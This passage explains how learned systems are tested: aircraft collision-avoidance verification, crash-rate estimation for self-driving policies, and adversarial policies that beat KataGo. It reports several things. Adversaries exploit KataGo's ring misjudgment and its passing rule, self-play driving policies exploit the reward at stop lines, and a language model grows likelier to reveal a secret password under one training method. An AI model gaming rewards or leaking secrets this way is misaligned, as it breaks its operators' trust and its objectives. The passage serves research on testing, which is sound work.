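The solver produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing. The researchers judged the 35 counterexamples to the second property acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. In the other counterexample, a network mistakenly disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

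A proof also depends on which cases the researchers include. They left three networks out of the test with an approaching intruder, and *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) found that two of them violate the property. Those two apply when the aircraft are 60 or 80 seconds from reaching the same altitude, so not turning may be reasonable. Katz and colleagues also could not fully guarantee Reluplex's answers, because it used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

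### From one output to a whole encounter

A network can have all the required properties and still allow a collision, because the proofs concern one piece of advice at one moment. Safety depends on how the aircraft moves and what the network advises from then on. Researchers call a proof about the network alone open-loop, and one about the network and aircraft together closed-loop.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted a closed-loop proof for the same 45 networks. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each network ran, which left a finite number of cases. They then divided the possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backward from each one. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the network would have given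 the advice needed to reach that group. If no earlier positions remained, the group was unreachable. If the path led back to a starting point outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, they replayed the path without rounding.

The tests were as easy as possible for the networks, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed their instructions instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even so, the method usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into danger.

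Many of these failures were hard to find with random simulation. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, batches of 1.5 million simulations averaged 0.07 near collisions each, or about one per 21 million simulations. In every failure found across 100 batches, the protected aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or less, while Bak and Tran's method found a failure at 964 feet per second.

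When they restricted the protected aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof does not cover the original, unrounded networks. It also checks for near collisions only once a second, so it could miss some, since two aircraft closing at 2,200 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in under half a second.

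*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports closed-loop proofs without this kind of rounding, but only for two simplified open-source systems. According to Bak and Tran, one such proof took 227 processor-hours, even with both aircraft's speeds fixed.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Proofs about single outputs have become much faster. The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test in an annual competition for verification programs. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists times of about 1 to 28 seconds for many of these problems, whereas Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per proof of the first property in the table. The hardware and the mix of problems differ, so the exact speedup is uncertain. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner,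 Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, calculates upper and lower bounds through the whole network on a graphics processor and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose. The competition also includes image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for each ACAS Xu network. But the image classifier problems often involve checking only whether small changes to one picture can alter its label, which is much narrower than checking a property for every approaching aircraft.

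Rounding errors remain a problem. In 2026 the organizers stopped accepting counterexamples whose inputs were slightly outside the allowed range, because one program could prove a property that another "disproved" with such an input. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in cases very close to a boundary can still depend on how the computer does its arithmetic.

Closed-loop proofs have advanced less. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of an automated drug-delivery system, explains that programs which track all reachable states work only over a limited time, because small approximations build up at every step. A barrier certificate instead defines a boundary around the safe states and proves that no single step can cross it. This proof covers any length of time, but it requires finding a suitable boundary first. A related approach uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every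 step as a system settles toward its target. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new technique in α,β-CROWN can more than halve the time needed to verify neural versions of these functions.

Some researchers bound the probability of failure instead of ruling failures out. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property, given how likely each input is.

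Another solution is to correct the network's mistakes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate the tables of the simplified open-source systems. They then compared the networks with the tables at every grid point and stored the table's answer wherever the two differed. The networks matched at least 97% of the entries, so the list of corrections was short. For horizontal advice, the network and its corrections together were nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table and matched it at every grid point. The full ACAS X tables can be up to 10,000 times larger than these, and the comparison does not cover states between grid points. A corrected network also reproduces any bad advice in the table, so engineers still need to search the table for failures.

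## Automated driving: estimating how often rare crashes occur

Adaptive stress testing found ways for an aircraft system to fail, but it could not estimate how often those failures would happen in flight. For driverless cars, how often they crash is often the main question, because they would replace human drivers, who also crash.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy through self-play, without recordings of human driving. Copies of the policy controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulator, Gigaflow. The policy earned reward for reaching its goals and keeping to its lane, and lost reward for collisions and running red lights or stop signs. The researchers varied the weights on these rewards, so some copies drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against traffic. Gigaflow simulated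 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

In a long simulated test, the trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or just over 3 million km, between incidents. For comparison, the paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers and one crash per 24,800 km for drivers in San Francisco. The policy looks nearly four times as safe as human drivers by the first figure and 120 times as safe by the second.

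### Traffic made of cautious copies

The traffic in this test was easier than in training. The researchers reduced the random noise in the vehicles' movements, let the policy act more often and set every road user to put safety first. The other drivers were copies of the same policy, so they were cautious too. The simulator also gave the policy the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so the test left out most of the mistakes that cameras and image-recognition software make. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make claims about such policies on real roads until researchers have transferred them there.

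The same policy collided far more often in Waymax, a benchmark based on recorded street scenes in which simple rules control the other drivers. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers examined all 187 and blamed 104 on the simulated drivers, which sometimes swerved straight into the car, and five on the policy. The other 78 scenarios began with a collision already under way. Each scenario covers less than 100 m, so the policy drove less than 4,410 km in total, and its five collisions amount to at least one per 880 km. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and much of that difference probably comes from the traffic. They are not directly comparable, though, because the rule-based drivers contributed to some of the five collisions and short recorded scenes are not typical driving.

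*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) suggests why self-play traffic can make a policy look safer than it is. Its policies, trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Such a policy will seldom crash among copies of itself if the copies do give way. The policies also ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and scored below Gigaflow's policy on two benchmarks.

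Simulator errors also matter more as crashes become rarer. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that extremely rare bugs could account for most of the recorded collisions and off-road events, and they watched videos of these events to find and fix the bugs.

### The rule of three

A test with no crashes does not mean that the crash rate is zero. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

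(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes n trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, for example, the bound is about 0.3%. If one trial fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death during the test would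 raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the rate takes much longer than bounding it. If a test records x deaths, chance makes that count vary by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. A margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
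|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A safer car makes the second task harder because it has fewer crashes to count. The calculations assume that every mile carries the same risk, independent of the other miles. But a million miles on dry, wide streets provide little evidence about crash risk on icy ones. A software update can also change the crash rate, so miles driven before the update are weaker evidence about the new version.

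Gigaflow could simulate 275 million miles in about 60 hours for less than $2,300. If the policy had no fatal crashes in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its death rate in Gigaflow's traffic, but that bound might not hold on real streets, where traffic is different.

### Sampling dangerous traffic more often

Even in a simulator, most of the computing time goes to uneventful driving. An evaluator can save much of it by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in real driving, then correcting the results with importance weights, as in the sepsis studies. Here, each weight is the situation's natural probability divided by its probability in the test.

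Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 encounters. The policy crashes in 2% of these cases and in no others, so its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.02, or two per million encounters. In an ordinary simulation of 100,000 encounters, the expected number of crashes is 0.2, and the chance of seeing none is 82%. If none occur, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 per million, 15 times the true rate.

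Now suppose the evaluator makes half of the 100,000 encounters sharp cut-ins. Each cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 2% of the 50,000 cut-ins, or 1,000, end in a crash, so the estimate is

1,000 × 0.0002 / 100,000 = 0.000002

or two per million, as it should be. Chance typically changes the number of crashes by about 31, so the estimate has a typical error of about 3%. Ordinary simulation would need about 500 million encounters to match this, or 5,000 times as many.

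The 3% error can be misleading if the policy has another weakness. Suppose it also crashes in 30% of encounters with a tire lying in the road, and one encounter in 100,000 involves a tire. These crashes raise the true rate from two to five per million. Half of the tests come from ordinary traffic, but the expected number of tire crashes among them is 0.15. There is an 86% chance that none occurs, in which case the evaluator reports a rate of about two per million with a small margin of error. If one occurs, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 22 per million. The estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, although most are too low and the rest are far too high. If the simulator never places a tire in the road, the average is also too low.

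### Learning which situations to sample

In the example, the evaluator already knew that cut-ins were dangerous. A program can also learn which situations to test, and *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to do this. An agent that controls the surrounding traffic can discover dangerous combinations of maneuvers, but only from the maneuvers its designers made available. If it can brake and change lanes but cannot drop a tire, it will never find the second weakness.

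Uesato and colleagues train a program to predict which situations will make a policy fail. A good policy fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they reuse data from its training, when weaker versions of the policy failed more often. They then test the situations with the highest predicted risk more often and reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

If situation x has a natural probability of p(x) and the policy fails in it with probability f(x), the most precise estimate comes from sampling x in proportion to

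p(x) × √f(x)

In the example, this gives 0.0001 × √0.02 = 0.0000141 for cut-ins and 0.00001 × √0.3 = 0.0000055 for tires. The evaluator should therefore use 72% of the tests for cut-ins and 28% for tires. With 100,000 tests, the estimate of five crashes per million would have a typical error of about 1%.

Uesato and colleagues tested their method on a simulated humanoid and a simulated driving task. The method found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than ordinary testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. The estimates are unbiased even when the predictions are inaccurate, as long as every situation that could cause a failure has some chance of being selected.

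An inaccurate predictor can still make a failure very hard to find. A weak driving policy may crash at the first junction and never reach the situations where a better one struggles. A policy might also start relying on other drivers to cooperate only late in training, when few crashes remain to learn from. If the predictor gives a dangerous situation a risk near zero, the evaluator will rarely test it. As a safeguard, the evaluator can take a tenth of the tests from ordinary traffic so that no weight exceeds ten, but those tests find unexpected failures no faster than ordinary simulation does.

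### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so an evaluator may be able to use near misses to estimate the crash rate. One measure of a near miss is the time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

An evaluator can estimate the crash rate without observing a crash by extrapolating from near misses. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters, the time to collision falls below 2 seconds in 1,000 cases, below 1.5 seconds in 100 and below 1 second in ten. Each time the threshold drops by half a second, the number of cases falls tenfold. If the pattern continues, the time to collision will fall below 0.5 seconds once in 10,000 encounters and reach zero, meaning a crash, once in 100,000.

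Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, describes when such patterns should continue. Let X measure how close an encounter comes to a crash, with higher values being closer. For many distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow

P(X > u + x, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. As ξ approaches zero, the probability falls by the same factor at each step, as in the example. If ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly, so extreme events are more common. If ξ is negative, it falls faster and eventually reaches zero.

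Small errors in ξ greatly change the predicted crash rate. If 88 encounters had fallen below 1.5 seconds instead of 100, with the other two counts unchanged, the best-fitting ξ would be about 0.05 and the predicted crash rate would be one in 42,000. With 114 encounters, ξ would be about −0.05 and the predicted rate would be one in 400,000. Chance could easily produce either count, so the data are too few to distinguish between crash rates that differ almost tenfold.

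The method also assumes that near misses and crashes have the same causes. A car that brakes late for pedestrians will have many near misses before it hits someone. But a car that cannot detect a tire in the road will not brake for it, so the first sign of the problem may be a crash.

### Training a policy whose worst case can be forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies a similar extrapolation using language models and a simple navigation task instead of driving. Each test gets a score for how close the system came to failing. The evaluator plots the logarithm of the fraction of tests above each score, fits a straight line to the highest few scores, and extends it to predict the worst score in a much larger number of uses.

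The forecasts can be far too low. On user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all eleven language models tested. The researchers identify three sources of error: the highest test scores are partly luck, the true relationship may be curved, and the tests may lack a rare kind of task that appears in use. The missing task corresponds to the tire in the road.

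Schwarzer and Niekum change the system to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of training tasks into a small group, which represents the tests, and a large group, which represents later use. They extend a line from the small group's highest scores to predict the highest scores in the large group, then adjust the system to reduce the squared error.

A system could also make the forecast accurate by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model to make its chance of revealing a secret password easier to forecast. When they used the same split throughout and no safeguard, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a score.

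In the navigation task, a policy crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually includes none of these, while the 1,920 layouts that represent later use include about three. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and cut the policy's worst regret (the return it lost compared with the best possible route) to less than a third of its original value.

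Training the policy only to earn more return on the same layouts reduced the forecast error just as much, by a factor of 15. The new method had a clear advantage only after the researchers also corrected the forecasts for their remaining average error. The reduction was then 52-fold with the new method and 26-fold with ordinary training. The training layouts included traps, and the researchers tested the policy only on the kinds of layout it had trained on. A hazard missing from both training and testing could still make the forecast badly wrong.

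### Driverless taxis on public roads

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to measure some crash rates directly. Waymo, the largest US operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

These results are for a whole system, not a single learned policy. They depend on the sensors, the software that interprets their data, the maps, the vehicles, the support staff and the company's decisions about where to operate. Waymo also updated its software over those years. The figures therefore do not measure the safety of a policy like Gigaflow's, which has never driven a real car.

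Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver of a passenger vehicle in the same cities, on the same types of road. It takes the human crash rates from police records and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. By this comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or about 183 instead of 1,024. The table gives the numbers for the main crash types, whoever was at fault.

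| Type of crash with an injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

The human figures include a correction for unreported crashes, because a national estimate suggests that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

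Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or three instead of about 58. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Some results for single cities are much weaker. Waymo's cars had no such crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and Waymo lists both as a 100% reduction. In Los Angeles, the cars drove 67.1 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, they drove only 8.6 million miles, and the upper bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. At that human rate, the chance of no serious crashes over the same distance is about 15%.

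The total distance is still too short to support strong conclusions about deaths, because at the national rate Kalra and Paddock use, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271.3 million miles.

Researchers outside the company have also found lower crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, though better driving by the taxi can do less to prevent these crashes.

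The two analyses differ sharply in some cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found a police-reportable crash rate 4% higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample. IIHS included crashes without injuries, which explains part of the difference. Waymo's adjustment for busier streets may also contribute, since its human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix.

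The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two further limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. Empty seats probably do not explain most of the difference in injuries, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed and 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

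The average human driver is also a fairly low standard. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than a sober, attentive one.

Crash rates also leave out failures that do not involve a collision. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so it excludes crashes that its cars helped cause without contact. According to a report on thevergetoday.pages.dev, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays can be fatal, but they seldom appear in the crash data that companies must send to the federal government.

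## Go: strong average play that an opponent can exploit

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but played ordinary Go so badly that a novice could beat it.

### How KataGo learned and how its rating works

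In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The program KataGo learned through self-play, meaning games against itself. Its neural network predicts which moves are promising in a given position and which player will win. Before each move, KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations. The move predictions guide the search, and the win predictions score the positions it reaches.

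Training then brings the network's move predictions closer to the moves the search preferred, and its win predictions closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which provides better training examples. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

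Go programs and players have Elo ratings, which summarize their results against other players. A player rated D points higher than another has a predicted win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points predicts a win rate of about 91%. KataGo had not played the world's best humans, so Wang and colleagues estimated its rating by comparing it with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, and later versions of KataGo were stronger still. They estimated that KataGo had about 4,500 points with a modest amount of search, compared with 3,845 for the best human. This gap predicts that KataGo would win about 98% of games between them.

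The prediction assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can fail. KataGo's training site uses a variety of networks in its rating games to avoid such effects, but they are all KataGo networks, so a weakness they share and never exploit will not lower their ratings.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a policy is how much the best possible opponent can gain against it, compared with what that opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly:

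exploitability(π) = the maximum over π′ of u(π′, π) − v*

Here u(π′, π) is the average payoff to an opponent using policy π′ against π, and v* is the opponent's payoff under perfect play. The policy π stays fixed while the opponent adapts to it. The measure takes the worst case over opponents, whereas the cart-pole tests took it over models of the physics.

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. One player always picks rock and another picks uniformly at random among the three moves. Both average zero against a crowd in which a third of people play each move. But an opponent who always plays paper gains 1 per round from the rock player and averages zero against the random player, so the two players' exploitabilities are 1 and 0.

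Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A trained adversary gives a lower bound on it, since the best possible opponent would do at least as well.

Gleave and colleagues had already used this approach on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They attacked policies that had learned by self-play to compete in two-player games such as a soccer penalty shootout. Those policies played below human level, so it was still unclear whether much stronger policies would be harder to exploit.

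### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary network, starting from random weights, in games against a fixed KataGo network. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. They trained the adversary only on its own moves because the goal was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

They also changed the adversary's search. Ordinary self-play search models the opponent as choosing moves the same way the player does. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Suppose a trap fails if the opponent answers it correctly, but KataGo's network does so only 5% of the time. An ordinary search might reject the trap, while the adversary's search would estimate that it works 95% of the time.

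A random network would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. They then gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. A visit is one step of the search and usually adds one position to the search tree.

The first adversary exploited the way games end. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and under the computer rules KataGo used, an area containing stones of both colors counts for neither player. KataGo passed while the adversary still had stray stones inside KataGo's territory, so that territory did not count. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but KataGo had trained under the computer rules. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search and took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's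 training.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost every game. They trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It learned a different attack, which also worked against the original KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
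| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last result comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 84%, but even the lower end would be a very poor result for KataGo.

If the players take each color equally often, perfect play by both would give an average payoff of zero. The adversary wins 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, for an average payoff of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1.

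By the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate would put the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo. But when the researchers let the public play it online, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level, after more than 2,300 games. A perfect Go player would probably beat KataGo nearly every time too, so the win rate is surprising mainly because the adversary is so weak.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

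Stones of one color connected along grid lines form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. In the second attack, the adversary first places a few stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a group that forms a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until escape is impossible. When the adversary captures the ring, KataGo loses so much of the board that the adversary wins the game.

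KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues judged that even a player with only a few months' experience might see how to save the ring. They also broke a ring by changing the color of one stone, without changing who was winning or which move was best. KataGo's evaluation changed greatly, which suggests that the ring shape itself causes the mistake.

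Such rings are rare in normal games, so self-play provides little practice with them. Both sides in self-play also share the same misjudgment. If neither side tries to capture the ring as a result, the mistake does not lose the game, and training gets no signal to correct it.

A person can use the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a popular Go server. The researcher also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. The same method beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

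### Three defenses and new adversaries

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after more training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

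In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied later versions of this defense and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer to find out whether the convolutional design caused the mistake. A convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, while a transformer can relate distant points directly.

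The table shows the results of adversaries trained against each defended program. The 27% result comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that ran the study.

| Defense | Attack | Program's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
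| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture one, but the rules forbid the move because it would repeat an earlier board position.

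The defenses made some attacks harder. The separately trained adversary usually won at 512 visits, a superhuman setting, but almost never at 4,096. After nine rounds, the defended program also beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. Training against a known attack works well and takes fairly little compute, but the protection does not reliably carry over to new versions of the attack, even ones that a person would find very similar to the original.

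An evaluator who tests a defended program only against old adversaries will overestimate its safety. A new adversary can also fail because its training went badly. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the program it had trained to beat, which made those programs look safer than they were. The final adversary beat all of them, even when they searched deeply.

### Tests since 2024

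In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They played 30 games against the original adversary from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The adversary won about 24% of games against the mixed network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one.

This is good evidence that the mixed network evaluates these rings more accurately, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but lost 78% to a retrained adversary even though the transformer was using far more search.

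KataGo began moving to transformers for self-play in August 2026, and a transformer now has the highest rating on its training site. That rating comes from games against other KataGo networks, so it is not evidence that the new network handles circular groups correctly. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator includes circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

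Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks or training a population of different players. Neither approach has yet produced a top Go program that withstands newly trained adversaries.

### When the worst opponent matters

One view is that an unrestricted adversary is the right test for any system that people might attack. Go supports this view well because the adversary could only place stones or pass in a game, like any other player. Any legal move is a fair test in Go, whereas adaptive stress testing of aircraft systems has to favor likely disturbances.

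KataGo's history also supports the opposing view, that a trained adversary reveals little about performance against ordinary opponents. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before their work. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes a service that uses KataGo to analyze people's games. A customer who wants to learn from past mistakes has no reason to set a trap for the program, so its average accuracy on ordinary games matters more to them than its exploitability.

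How much the weakness matters depends partly on what people gain by using it. Suppose a website's program beats 99% of ordinary opponents but only 10% of those who use the ring attack. If one opponent in 1,000 uses it, the program's overall win rate is still 98.9%. If the site then offers a prize for beating the program and half the opponents use the attack, the win rate falls to 54.5%. Past games would not predict this drop, because the prize changes how people play.

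Secrecy and usage limits also make an attack harder to find, but they offer less protection once someone has published it. Training the second adversary took about a million games, which would be hard to play against a program that limits each user to a few games a day. But an attacker can practice on a similar public program, and a person can learn the method from game records.

The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate. An adversary that wins 3.5% of its games does little harm in a Go tournament. Where a single success is enough to steal money or cause an injury, an attacker with the same success rate would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. An operator who can detect the first failure and stop the system faces much less risk.

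Even without attackers, an operator needs to know how varied the ordinary users are. Wang and colleagues tested an older KataGo network, without search, against a program that chose legal moves at random. KataGo lost every game, but adding a search of just four visits per move made it much harder to beat. Beginners do not play at random, but they make moves that seldom occur in a strong program's self-play. A test against only strong opponents could miss failures that beginners cause by accident.
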